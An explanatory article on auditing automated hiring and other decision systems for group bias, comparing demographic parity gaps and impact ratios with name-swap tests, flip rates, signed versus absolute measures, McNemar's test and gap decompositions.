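# Directional bias measures and parity measures in audits of automated decisions

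## Two ways to audit an automated decision

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to score, rank, and accept or refuse people. An audit checks whether the software treats some groups worse than others. If a system shortlists job applicants for a recruiter, an auditor can ask whether it selects men and women at equal rates. The auditor can also ask whether a particular applicant's result would change if the name on the résumé changed from Daniel to Laura.

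An auditor can compare acceptance rates between groups using only a record of who applied, who was accepted and which group each person belonged to. Testing whether an applicant's name affects the decision requires access to the system itself, because the auditor has to submit made-up applications and see the results.

### Comparing the rates of two groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. Other writers call it a "sensitive attribute" or "sensitive feature".

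The favourable outcome is the decision the affected person would want, which here means a place on the shortlist. This is obvious in hiring but easy to get backwards elsewhere, because many systems make predictions about people that may be bad news. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) gives language models three yes-or-no tasks: predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a borrower will default next month. A "yes" is presumably welcome in the income task and plainly unwelcome in the other two. In those two, an auditor who counts every "yes" as favourable will get the size of a group difference right but its direction wrong.

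Demographic parity holds when a system gives the favourable outcome to two groups at equal rates, which Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, call the simplest of the common tests for discrimination. The demographic parity gap is the distance from that ideal among the people whom the system actually assessed:

gap = Pr(shortlisted, given a man) − Pr(shortlisted, given a woman)

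The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements a city law on automated hiring tools, includes an illustrative audit of a résumé screener. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%), a gap of one percentage point in favour of men.

Conventions differ on whether to write a gap as +1, −1 or plain 1. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) subtracts the rate of Group 1 from the rate of Group 0, so a positive value means Group 0 does better. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) subtracts the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's. The software toolkit Fairlearn drops the sign. According to its *Common fairness metrics*, its function returns the absolute difference between the highest and lowest selection rates. In the toolkit's worked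 example, three groups have rates of 75%, 50% and 50%, and the function returns 0.25, which doesn't show which group had the highest rate. So anyone who reports a gap has to say whether it is signed or absolute and, if signed, which group's rate is subtracted from which.

The impact ratio makes the same comparison by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the city's example, the ratio is 1.00 for men and 0.979 for women. The city also requires ratios by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these with sex. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In a second illustrative audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

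The gap and the ratio can leave quite different impressions of the same system. A screener that shortlists 48% of men and 47% of women has a gap of one percentage point, and so does a harsher screener that shortlists 2% of men and 1% of women. The women's impact ratio is 0.979 for the first screener and 0.5 for the second.

Neither number is enough to determine where a difference comes from. A group's selection rate depends on how many of its members are qualified and how often the system accepts qualified and unqualified people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) expresses the rate as this mixture. A gap may therefore reflect who applied, how the system handled them, or both. Equal rates don't guarantee good treatment either. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from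 the other, as long as the percentages match. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the system to accept qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for unqualified applicants.

### Changing the name on one application

An attribute swap changes the protected attribute, or a cue for it such as a name, and holds the rest of the case fixed. Economists use the same idea in correspondence audits, which predate the software. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that match in everything relevant to the job and differ in one signal, most famously a name that sounds white or Black. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to software, testing a matching algorithm instead of an employer.

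Changing Daniel to Laura changes a word from which the system might infer sex, not anyone's actual sex. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where they swap identity words in online comments and say that they are manipulating the content of a text, not the identities of real people. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the auditor still has to decide what else in the text to change. If Laura's résumé mentions that she captained the women's hockey team, changing only the name makes Daniel's version look odd, but changing the team as well means that the two versions differ in more than a name.

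A swap pair is two versions of one case that differ only by an attribute swap. Here, men are group A and women are group B. The system decides each version separately, so a pair has four possible results. The counts below are from an invented audit of 1,000 pairs.

| Version with a man's name (A) | Version with a woman's name (B) | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | Both accepted | 430 |
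| Rejected | Rejected | Both rejected | 480 |
| Accepted | Rejected | Only A accepted (A-favoured pair) | 60 |
| Rejected | Accepted | Only B accepted (B-favoured pair) | 30 |

In 910 of these pairs the name made no difference to the decision. The other 90 are flips. Two summaries follow directly from the table:

flip rate = A-favoured share + B-favoured share = 6% + 3% = 9%

net difference = A-favoured share − B-favoured share = 6% − 3% = 3 percentage points

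The flip rate measures how often changing the name changes the decision, whichever group gains, while the net difference measures how much the flips favour one group. If there had been 45 flips each way, the flip rate would still be 9%, but the net difference would be zero because opposite flips cancel out.

Auditors can choose which outcomes in the table to combine. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reports hiring tests in which one Black and one white applicant try for the same job. He gives each of the four outcomes its own column: both get the job, neither does, only the white applicant does, or only the Black applicant does. He then adds the first two together as equal treatment and keeps the last two separate. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, keep "both yes" and "both no" separate but combine the two kinds of flip as "mixed". That suits their purpose, which is to see whether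 a model's written-out reasoning creates or removes flips, but readers can't tell from the mixed state which group gained.

A directional measure counts the two kinds of flip separately or keeps the sign of a difference. We can check whether a measure is directional by exchanging the labels A and B and seeing whether its value changes. The net difference is directional because it changes from +3 to −3, while the flip rate is not because it stays at 9%. By the same check, an absolute parity gap is not directional. A signed parity gap is, but it gives only the direction of the total.

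Counting changed decisions is also a fairly coarse measure. A shortlisting system normally scores or ranks applicants before applying a cutoff, so a new name can move a candidate from fortieth place to sixtieth without changing any decision. Yashwant and colleagues separately ask whether a swap shifts a candidate's score or rank, whether it moves the candidate across the cutoff, and whether the shifts fall mostly on particular groups. Measures of score differences can also hide the direction of an effect, as counts of decisions can. Garg and colleagues average the absolute difference in score between a text and its swapped versions, which gives the size of the effect but not its sign.

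One audit can use both approaches, though comparisons are harder with more than two groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, compares scores across six groups using the range between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of a case. A range has no reference group, so the benchmark also reports differences from one fixed group. For decisions, it relies mainly on a flip rate computed pair by pair, but it also reports the difference in groups' rates of positive decisions.

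Swap tests are also limited, because they cover only the cue that the auditor changed. Hardt and colleagues describe "redundant encodings", other features from which a system can work out the protected attribute. If a shortlisting system ignores names but marks down anyone with a gap in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, then changing Laura to Daniel will produce no flips, because the employment gap remains in both versions.

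Neither approach is a complete test of fairness, even when the two are used together. A system that rejects every applicant has a parity gap and a flip rate of zero, as does one that shortlists people by an irrelevant feature equally common among men and women. Yeom and Tschantz treat tests of this kind as diagnostics, where a failure is a reason to examine the model and its data, and they hold that no single criterion can ensure fairness.

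### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

The phrase "asymmetric bias metric" has no standard definition. Writers on swap tests use "asymmetric", or the idea behind it, for at least three different things.

"Asymmetry" can refer to which group a flip favours, as it does in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026). The paper presents a language model with one decision proposed by a man and another proposed by a woman, swaps the genders, and examines the cases in which the model's support changes. Asymmetry here means that the changes favour one gender more often than the other, as opposed to random instability. In the table above, it is the contrast between 60 and 30. The following sections are mainly about this meaning.

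The direction in which the auditor makes the swap, from group A to group B or from B to A, does not determine which group gains. Suppose the auditor starts from real applications. A man's résumé fails, but passes when the auditor gives it a woman's name. A woman's résumé passes, but fails when the auditor gives it a man's name. The swaps go in opposite directions, yet the decision favours the woman's name in both cases. Counting the two directions separately can still be useful, because the men and women who apply may have different sorts of résumé, and one sort may be closer to the cutoff.

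The edit may not be reversible, either. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes a program that exchanges gendered words in novels. It changes "gown" to "coat" but leaves "coat" alone, and changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but never "mayor" to "mayoress". An auditor who ran a word list like that over résumés twice would not always get the original text back. Yashwant and colleagues avoid the issue of a starting group by writing base résumés with no identity signals, then adding one signal at a time.

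Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, also count by starting group, but their method reverses the swap test. They start with applicants whom a model has refused, for example for a loan, and use a program to alter details such as income or length of contract until the model approves. A second model then predicts the applicant's sex from the altered profile. If refused women have to look like men to get the loan, but refused men do not have to look like women, the researchers take that as a sign of bias. They compute the share of such changes separately for each starting group and look for a difference close to zero. They use "flip" to mean a change in the predicted group, whereas a flip in a swap pair is a change in the decision.

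The remaining meaning concerns whether harm to one group counts for more than equal harm to another. Hardt and colleagues describe a rule of this type, which compares the selection rate of one named group with 80% of the other group's rate. A large enough shortfall triggers the rule only if it affects the named group. In a swap test, an auditor could count every A-favoured pair twice, reasoning that women have been shut out of the occupation for longer. The counts of 60 and 30 would then become 120 and 30. The factor of two is a legal or ethical judgement that audit data cannot supply, and readers can dispute it only if the auditor also publishes the unweighted counts.

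Yashwant and colleagues come close to this third usage when they define bias by the group a system disadvantages rather than the group it favours. With two groups and one pair, the distinction makes no difference, because a decision that favours the man's version disfavours the woman's. The distinction matters when there are several groups, or a neutral baseline that every version can fall below.

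Related papers use "asymmetric" and "direction" in other senses. Garg and colleagues use "asymmetric counterfactuals" for swaps that ought to change the answer. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a filter for abusive comments should not have to treat them alike. Pan and colleagues call an effect asymmetric when a model's reasoning creates more flips than it removes, whoever benefits. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) write about the direction in which a trained model amplifies a bias between a protected attribute, such as gender, and a task, such as cooking. Because the term has several meanings, "the system shows asymmetric bias" conveys very little, and it is much clearer to report the counts, such as "60 pairs in 1,000 favoured the man's version and 30 favoured the woman's".

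## How opposite changes cancel in a group gap

Let N be the number of swap pairs in an audit, a the number of A-favoured pairs (man's name) and b the number of B-favoured pairs (woman's name). The flip rate, the net difference and a third summary, the balance, are then:

flip rate = (a + b) / N

net difference = (a − b) / N

balance = (a − b) / (a + b)

The balance runs from −1, when every flip favours group B, to +1, when every flip favours group A. In the invented audit above, where 60 flips favour A and 30 favour B, it is 0.33. The net difference is the flip rate multiplied by the balance, so it can be small either because flips are rare or because they split evenly. The balance is also a poor summary on its own, because it is +1 even if only one pair in 1,000 flips and that flip favours A.

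### Why the net difference is itself a parity gap

Let c be the number of pairs in which the system accepts both versions. It then accepts a + c of the men's versions and b + c of the women's. The difference between the two acceptance rates is

(a + c) / N − (b + c) / N = (a − b) / N

which is the net difference. In the invented audit the system accepts 490 men's versions (49%) and 460 women's versions (46%), so anyone with those two totals could work out the net difference of 3 points without knowing which versions belonged together. The net difference is therefore a demographic parity gap, though one measured on the auditor's own made-up applications, where both groups have identical qualifications. The gap among real applicants may be quite different.

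The two acceptance rates barely constrain the flip rate. With 1,000 pairs, rates of 49% for men and 46% for women could result from 30 flips, all in favour of men (a flip rate of 3%), or from 490 flips in favour of men and 460 in favour of women (a flip rate of 95%). An auditor who runs a swap test and publishes only the net difference discards the information that the pairing provided.

Publishing a and b separately keeps it. So does publishing the flip rate together with the signed net difference, because readers can recover the two shares:

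A-favoured share = (flip rate + net difference) / 2

B-favoured share = (flip rate − net difference) / 2

At least one commercial tool makes the mistake of subtracting one direction from the other. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* describes a metric in SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning. For each member of a disfavoured group, the software finds similar members of the favoured group and checks whether their predictions differ from that person's. (This method, which compares real people instead of edited copies, has its own section below.) It then subtracts the number of differences that favour the disfavoured group from the number that go against it, and divides the result by that group's size. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* explains that values near zero occur when the two kinds of difference are about equally common. A user who sees a zero can't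 tell whether there were no differences or several hundred in each direction.

Separating flips by direction can change which system looks worse. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports all flips and, separately, "harmed" decisions, in which the person would have advanced but for their protected attributes. On Adult, a dataset of US census records, 8.0% of decisions flip but only 0.90% are harmed. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 2.7% flip and 2.65% are harmed. The flip rate is about three times higher on Adult, but the harm rate is about three times higher on COMPAS. Harm is defined relative to each person's real record, so harmed men and harmed women count toward the same total. To recover a and b, a reader would also need the numbers of harmed and helped decisions for each group.

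### A gap of zero with 160 flips

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 new pairs of résumés to a shortlisting system. The system accepts both versions in 420 pairs and rejects both in another 420. In 80 pairs it accepts only the man's version, and in 80 only the woman's. It accepts 500 men's versions and 500 women's versions in total, so the parity gap and the net difference are both zero. But the flip rate is 16%, because the name on the résumé changed the result in 160 pairs.

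These totals don't show whether the flips follow a pattern. Some of them could be random, since many language models give different answers to the same input. But suppose that half of the pairs were applications for engineering jobs and half for nursing jobs, and that the flips divided like this:

| | Engineering | Nursing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| A-favoured (man's name) | 70 | 10 | 80 |
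| B-favoured (woman's name) | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Net difference, in points | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Balance | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

A man's name raises the chance of being shortlisted by 12 percentage points in engineering and lowers it by 12 points in nursing. These effects add up to zero, but it would be odd to call the system unbiased, since a woman who wants to be an engineer doesn't benefit from the advantage other women have in nursing.

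The zero net difference also depends on which cases the auditor chooses. With 800 engineering applications and 200 nursing applications, and the same behaviour within each job type, the pooled net difference would be 7.2 points in favour of men. Reversing the proportions would make it 7.2 points in favour of women.

Such reversals occur in real audits. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, then changed each patient's gender and first name. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the two versions different levels in 9.9% of pairs. In those pairs, it rated the woman's version less urgent 111 times for every 100 times it rated the man's less urgent, and the confidence interval for that ratio included parity. The number of women's versions rated less urgent per 100 men's was 80 for patients aged 18 to 44,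 116 for those aged 45 to 64, and 168 for those aged 65 and over. The model leaned slightly against younger men and more clearly against older women. The study has 15 such ratios, one for each of five models in each of three age bands, so some of the variation between them is likely to be chance.

The parity gap for the same model was 0.4 percentage points, but cancellation only partly explains why it is so small. Young and Matthews compute the gap at one cutoff, between the two most urgent levels and the other three, so a patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 counts as a flip but does not affect the gap. When a flip rate and a gap cover different decisions, the difference between them does not measure how much has cancelled.

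### McNemar's test

A split of 60 flips to 30 could be luck. The usual way to check is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data. The null hypothesis is that each flip is equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a fair coin. Pairs that did not flip play no part in the calculation. With a reasonable number of flips, the auditor computes

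(a − b)² / (a + b)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For 60 and 30 this is 900 / 90 = 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 audits.

With fewer flips, the version of the test matters more. The exact version uses the binomial distribution directly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes exact methods as overly conservative and the chi-squared approximation as prone to too many false alarms. It recommends a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed result. For 16 flips one way and 6 the other, the exact p-value is 0.053, the mid-p value is 0.035 and the chi-squared value is 0.033. An auditor using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would reach a different verdict with the exact test than with the other two,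 so it is best to choose the version before seeing the data.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that make clinical decisions, points out that the test needs only one decision per version, not repeated runs, provided that the cases are independent. If the patient's group has no effect on the probability of a decision, random flips are equally likely to go either way. But they can still hide a real difference. With 260 flips one way and 230 the other in 1,000 pairs, the net difference is 3 percentage points, as it was with 60 and 30, but the statistic falls from 10 to 1.8 and the result is no longer significant.

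McNemar's test has the same weakness as the net difference, because it also depends on a − b. For the shortlisting system with 80 flips each way, the statistic is exactly zero. It is 60² / 80 = 45 for engineering alone and 45 again for nursing, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion audits. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a count of flips has no direction and that a signed test can miss opposed effects that cancel across cases. A significant result is good evidence that the swap matters on balance, but a non-significant one shows at most that the flips don't clearly lean towards one group, and the name may still matter a great deal.

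Researchers also apply the test to other pairs of counts. Pan and colleagues use it to compare the flips that a model's written-out reasoning creates with those it removes. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, they count 3,508 created and 620 removed, a highly significant difference. This comparison tests whether reasoning makes decisions more sensitive to the swap, not who gains from it.

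### Signed and absolute changes in scores

The same problem arises when a system gives scores. Suppose three systems each score four résumés on a 100-point scale, and the auditor records how each score changes when a man's name replaces a woman's.

| Changes in score | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +10, +10, +10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| −10, −10, −10, −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
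| +10, +10, −10, −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An absolute parity gap in scores is the absolute value of the mean change, so it is the same for the system that favours men and the one that favours women. The mean absolute change is the same for all three systems. The signed mean separates the first two, but for the third it is zero, as it would be for a system that ignored names. As with flips, an auditor who reports both the signed mean and the mean absolute change gives readers enough to work out the gains in each direction. Half the sum of the two measures is the average gain for men's names, and half of what remains after subtracting the signed mean from the mean absolute change is the average gain for women's.

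Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, uses the mean absolute change. Singh calls a classifier symmetric if its output stays the same when every sensitive attribute flips and everything else stays fixed, and measures the violation as

V = average of |f(x) − f(Tx)|

where f(x) is the predicted probability of a favourable outcome for person x, and Tx is the same person with the attributes flipped. To reduce V, Singh adds the average squared difference to the quantity that the classifier minimises during training. Squaring removes the sign too, but this does little harm in training, where the aim is to shrink every difference whichever group it favours. The method cuts V by upwards of 90%, at a cost of around 5% in accuracy. All four datasets are synthetic, and Singh built in an advantage for one gender and one race, so the direction of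 the bias was never in doubt. An auditor of a real system doesn't have that knowledge and couldn't get it from V.

Flipping every attribute at once can also make opposite effects mostly cancel within a single pair, before any averaging. In the two datasets with the most bias, Singh adds 1.8 to the log-odds of a favourable outcome for the advantaged gender and 1.35 for the advantaged race. For a person with both advantages, the double flip lowers the log-odds by 3.15. For a person with only the advantaged gender, it subtracts 1.8 and adds 1.35, a net drop of only 0.45. Taking absolute values afterwards can't recover the effects that cancelled. Auditors can avoid this cancellation by swapping one attribute at a time.

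The choice between signed and absolute measures is older than language-model audits. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and ran models that score toxicity and sentiment. Their signed measure, "score sensitivity", is the average change in score for one name. For toxicity on Reddit comments, it ranged from a fall of almost 0.02 to a rise of more than 0.03. Their absolute measure, "score range", is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that one comment receives under different names, and it averaged more than 0.10. The range may be larger partly because opposite changes cancel across comments in the signed average, but a range over many names also tends to be larger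 than an average shift.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured changes in the label "toxic". Their "label distance" is the share of comments whose label changes, among those labelled toxic in at least one of two versions. In the notation for pairs, this is (a + b) / (a + b + c), which excludes pairs that get a "no" both times. Like the flip rate, it doesn't show the direction of the changes. For the audit with 60 and 30 flips, it would be 17%, compared with a flip rate of 9%. In their data, label distance ranged from about 10% to 40%, depending on the cutoff for toxicity.

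There is a reasonable case for preferring signed measures when looking for systematic bias, because erratic changes tend to cancel in a signed mean. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) says in a footnote that the mean absolute change can be useful for evaluating a model but is less relevant to systematic bias. However, strong biases in opposite directions also cancel, so a system with such biases can have the same large mean absolute change and near-zero signed mean as one that is merely erratic.

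Measures based on a range have no direction, as *AgentFairBench* shows for its six-group score range. Shuffling the six group labels within each case can't change the highest and lowest scores, so every shuffle gives the same range as the real labels. A test that compares the real labels with shuffled ones therefore returns a p-value of 1, however biased the system is. The benchmark instead averages each group's scores across cases and takes the range of those averages, which does depend on the labels. Opposite changes can then cancel across cases, as in any other signed mean.

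*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measures how far a fact about a patient, such as being a caregiver, moves language models towards choosing that patient over another. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift for caregivers in the study, but its choice flipped in only 19% of cases because its probability of choosing the caregiver often started well below 50%. For age, the shifts went in the opposite direction and rarely crossed 50%, so the flip rate was zero. Because a count of flips can miss such shifts, the study uses the signed average shift as its main measure and reports flips beside it.

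Writers on bias amplification use "direction" in a different sense. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) studies image classifiers that exaggerate associations in their training data, and uses "direction" to refer to which prediction is at fault. In one set of photographs, 70% of the images with a keyboard also showed a man, while in the classifier's predictions the figure was 83%. The classifier could have been wrongly predicting keyboards in images of men, or men in images of keyboards. Measuring the two effects separately showed that it predicted too few keyboards in images of men and too many men in images of keyboards, so the error was mainly in the prediction of gender. The paper's argument resembles the one for counting flips separately, since an older measure had merged two effects that call for different remedies. But a positive value of the paper's measure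 means that a classifier has strengthened an association from its training data, and that association could favour either group.

### Computing better gaps

Someone who prefers parity measures could reply that this is only an argument against one badly chosen gap. An auditor can measure engineering and nursing separately, and can look at more than an average or a single cutoff.

The guide to Fairlearn illustrates the effect of pooling with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973, when men who applied were more likely to get in than women. But only four of the 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. The guide recommends checking parity within such subgroups. In the shortlisting example, this would reveal the gaps of +12 and −12 points, and the auditor would need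 only the acceptance rates for each job type, with no pairing.

Auditors should not average the subgroup gaps afterwards with their signs intact. SageMaker's conditional demographic disparity metric, for example, combines signed disparities from several subgroups, and AWS interprets a value near zero as no disparity "on average". Two subgroups with equal and opposite disparities can produce that value.

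Suppose the auditor drops the signs of the subgroup gaps before averaging, by adding up |a_g − b_g| for subgroups g = 1, 2, 3 and so on and dividing by N. This average is never smaller than the absolute net difference and never larger than the flip rate. In the example, it is 0 with no subgroups and 12% with two job types, while the flip rate is 16%. Splitting the cases further can only raise the average or leave it unchanged, and when every pair is its own subgroup, it equals the flip rate. We can therefore think of the flip rate as the limiting case of subgroup parity. An auditor of real applicants can't reach that limit, because each applicant appears only once.

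The auditor has to know which subgroups to examine. Suppose the 80 flips in each direction had been split evenly, 40 in each job type, because the system favours men's names on résumés with a career break and women's names on those without one. The gap would be zero in both engineering and nursing, and an auditor who hadn't recorded career breaks would find nothing. Testing many subgroups only partly solves this problem. Fairlearn's guide warns that small subgroups give unreliable results and that more comparisons produce more mistakes. With 20 subgroups and a 5% threshold, we should expect about one false alarm even if names have no effect on the system's decisions.

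The other repair is to compare whole distributions of scores. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, criticise two common gaps, the difference in average scores and the difference in the share of each group above a cutoff. For the first, they imagine a group with four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and another with six scores of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero, although four of the five people in the first group score lower than everyone in the second. For the second, they give one group scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 and 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.5, half of each group passes. With a cutoff of 0.6, nobody in the first group passes and half of the second does, a gap of 50 points. (The paper prints 0.67, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

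Han and colleagues propose two replacements. One is the area between the two groups' density curves, which show how common each score is. The other is the area between their cumulative curves, which show the share of each group at or below each score. The second is easier to interpret because it equals the absolute parity gap averaged over every cutoff from 0 to 1. Each area is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions, and so equal acceptance rates at any cutoff.

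Their experiments show that opposite differences between groups in different parts of the score range can cancel in the average, and that training can cause this. They trained two neural networks on the Adult data, the second with a penalty on the difference in average scores between racial groups. The penalty cut that difference from 20.0 points to 0.8, but the area between the groups' cumulative score curves fell only from 20.0 to 10.8. The first network scored one group lower across more or less the whole range. The second scored that group lower in some parts of the range and the other group lower in others, so the averages nearly matched. A developer who checked only the averages would have missed most of the remaining differences.

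Two groups can have identical score distributions even when the two versions of an individual case get different scores. Suppose a system gives the man's version 0.7 and the woman's version 0.3 for every engineering job, and the reverse for every nursing job. With equal numbers of each job, half of each group's versions score 0.7 and half score 0.3, so both of Han and colleagues' areas are zero. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the two versions in every pair get opposite decisions.

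Comparing distributions within each job type would catch this example, but it would still miss a pattern that depends on something the auditor hasn't recorded. In a swap test, the auditor can at least see that some decisions change when the name does, and knows which cases to read. An auditor who sorts the 160 flipped résumés by the name that gained might soon notice that many in one pile include career breaks. *AgentFairBench* applies the same idea statistically, dividing the variation in scores into several parts, including one for consistent differences between groups and one for group differences that vary from profile to profile. Opposite effects that cancel in the first part show up in the second, if the auditor has run each version more than once and can distinguish these effects from random variation.

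## When population gaps and swap tests disagree

The two versions of an application in a swap test have the same qualifications, but the men and women who actually apply for a job usually differ in experience, training and other ways. A system can therefore favour men's names by 10 points in a swap test and still accept male and female applicants at equal rates. It can also ignore names and accept men at a much higher rate than women.

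### Splitting the gap into two parts

Let h(x, a) be the probability that a system accepts an applicant with group marker a and other characteristics x. Suppose an auditor takes every real woman's application, changes the name to a man's, and runs the system again. This gives a third acceptance rate, for women marked as men, which we can add and subtract:

gap = men's rate − women's rate

= (rate for women marked as men − women's rate) + (men's rate − rate for women marked as men)

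In symbols, with E[… | B] for an average over real members of group B (women):

gap = E[h(X, A) − h(X, B) | B] + {E[h(X, A) | A] − E[h(X, A) | B]}

The first term is the average swap effect among women, which is the net difference in a swap test built from real women's applications. The second term compares men and women who all carry the same marker, so any difference between them must come from their other characteristics.

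Economists have used this identity since 1973, most famously to study wage gaps. They call it the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, or Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder, as in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025). In their terms, the first part of the gap is "unexplained" and the second "explained". They usually estimate from a regression what a woman with a given career would have earned as a man. An auditor with access to the software doesn't need that estimate, because they can run the software on the same case with the group changed.

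Some researchers split the second term again. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses a three-way division that Zhang and Bareinboim introduced in 2018. The direct effect, which a swap test measures, comes from the marker alone. The indirect effect runs through characteristics that group membership influences, such as a career break after childbirth. The spurious effect comes from background factors associated with both the group and the outcome. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines the spurious effect as the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had the same value of the protected attribute. The division matters when an organisation can justify one route but not another. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* requires each unjustified effect to be zero on its own, so that opposite effects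 can't offset each other.

### What each measure misses

Suppose a shortlisting system gives every applicant a 10-point better chance with a man's name, but the women who apply are better qualified.

| | Chance with a man's name | Chance with a woman's name | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 70% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Weak applicants | 30% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

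The system accepts 50% of men and 50% of women, but it would accept 60% of the same women if they had men's names. The swap effect is therefore +10 points and the difference in characteristics contributes −10, so the parity gap is zero. Only the swap test detects that women's names lower their acceptance rate by 10 points.

Now suppose another system never uses the group marker and decides by postcode. It accepts 60% of applicants from the north of a city and 20% from the south. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B live in the north, it accepts 50% of A and 30% of B. The gap is 20 points, but the swap effect is zero because changing the marker doesn't change the postcode. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives redlining as an example of discrimination through such a proxy. In redlining, lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods.

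*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* trains two kinds of model on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, without giving either of them the sex field. Both still predict high incomes more often for men, by about 19 percentage points. One likely reason is that the data include a family relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife". A swap test on the sex field would find no flips because the models don't take that field as input.

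The income gap in the data themselves is also about 19 points, and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 of them to the direct effect of gender. So this gap is mostly direct, while the gap of roughly the same size in the other analysis is not direct at all. The paper's analysis is about how people came to earn what they did, and its answer depends on an assumed causal diagram because nobody can rerun the labour market, whereas the other analysis is about software whose inputs are known.

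A gap due to characteristics isn't necessarily unfair. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where a model that had to satisfy parity between men and women would be too inaccurate to use. But an auditor can't use the decomposition to determine whether a characteristic is a legitimate reason for a decision, because it would put a postcode and a relevant qualification in the same term.

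Removing the swap effect can even create a population gap. *CAFP* (2026) describes a correction that runs a model with both values of the protected attribute and averages the two predictions. The result satisfies parity exactly if the attribute is independent of the other features and the groups are equal in size. Otherwise, according to the paper, the correction typically reduces disparities without eliminating them. In the first example above, however, it would give every strong applicant a 65% chance of acceptance and every weak one 25%, so the system would accept 45% of men and 55% of women. This 10-point gap would appear because the bias in favour of men's names had been offsetting the women's stronger qualifications.

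Both measures can also be zero in a system that treats one group very badly. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* proves that exact parity is compatible with any gap in true positive rates, the shares of qualified people whom the system accepts. In the extreme case, which resembles a system that Hardt and colleagues describe, the system accepts only qualified people from one group and only unqualified people from the other. If half of each group is qualified, both groups can have an acceptance rate of 50% while their true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

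If this system reads the group marker directly, a swap test will reveal the problem. Every decision flips, half in each direction, so the flip rate is 100% even though the net difference is zero. But if the system uses a postcode that exactly matches group membership, changing the marker changes no decisions. The auditor then sees no population gap and no flips, and can find the problem only by checking who was qualified.

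The paper's experiments show a milder version of this. A small neural network trained without a parity constraint had a gap of 18.3 points in favour of men, and its true positive rate was 8.7 points higher for men. A moderate limit on the difference in average scores cut the gap to 10.0 points, but made the true positive rate 8.7 points higher for women. These figures are averages over three runs, which varied by about 5 points. A simpler model's results shifted in the same direction, though its final difference of 3 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

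### The choice of starting group

The decomposition above starts from women's applications. An auditor could equally start from men's and give them women's names:

gap = E[h(X, A) − h(X, B) | A] + {E[h(X, B) | A] − E[h(X, B) | B]}

The parts may differ even when the total is the same. Suppose a system scores applicants out of 100, adds 5 points for a man's name, and accepts anyone with at least 60. A name can change the decision only for applicants whose score without the bonus is at least 55 but below 60.

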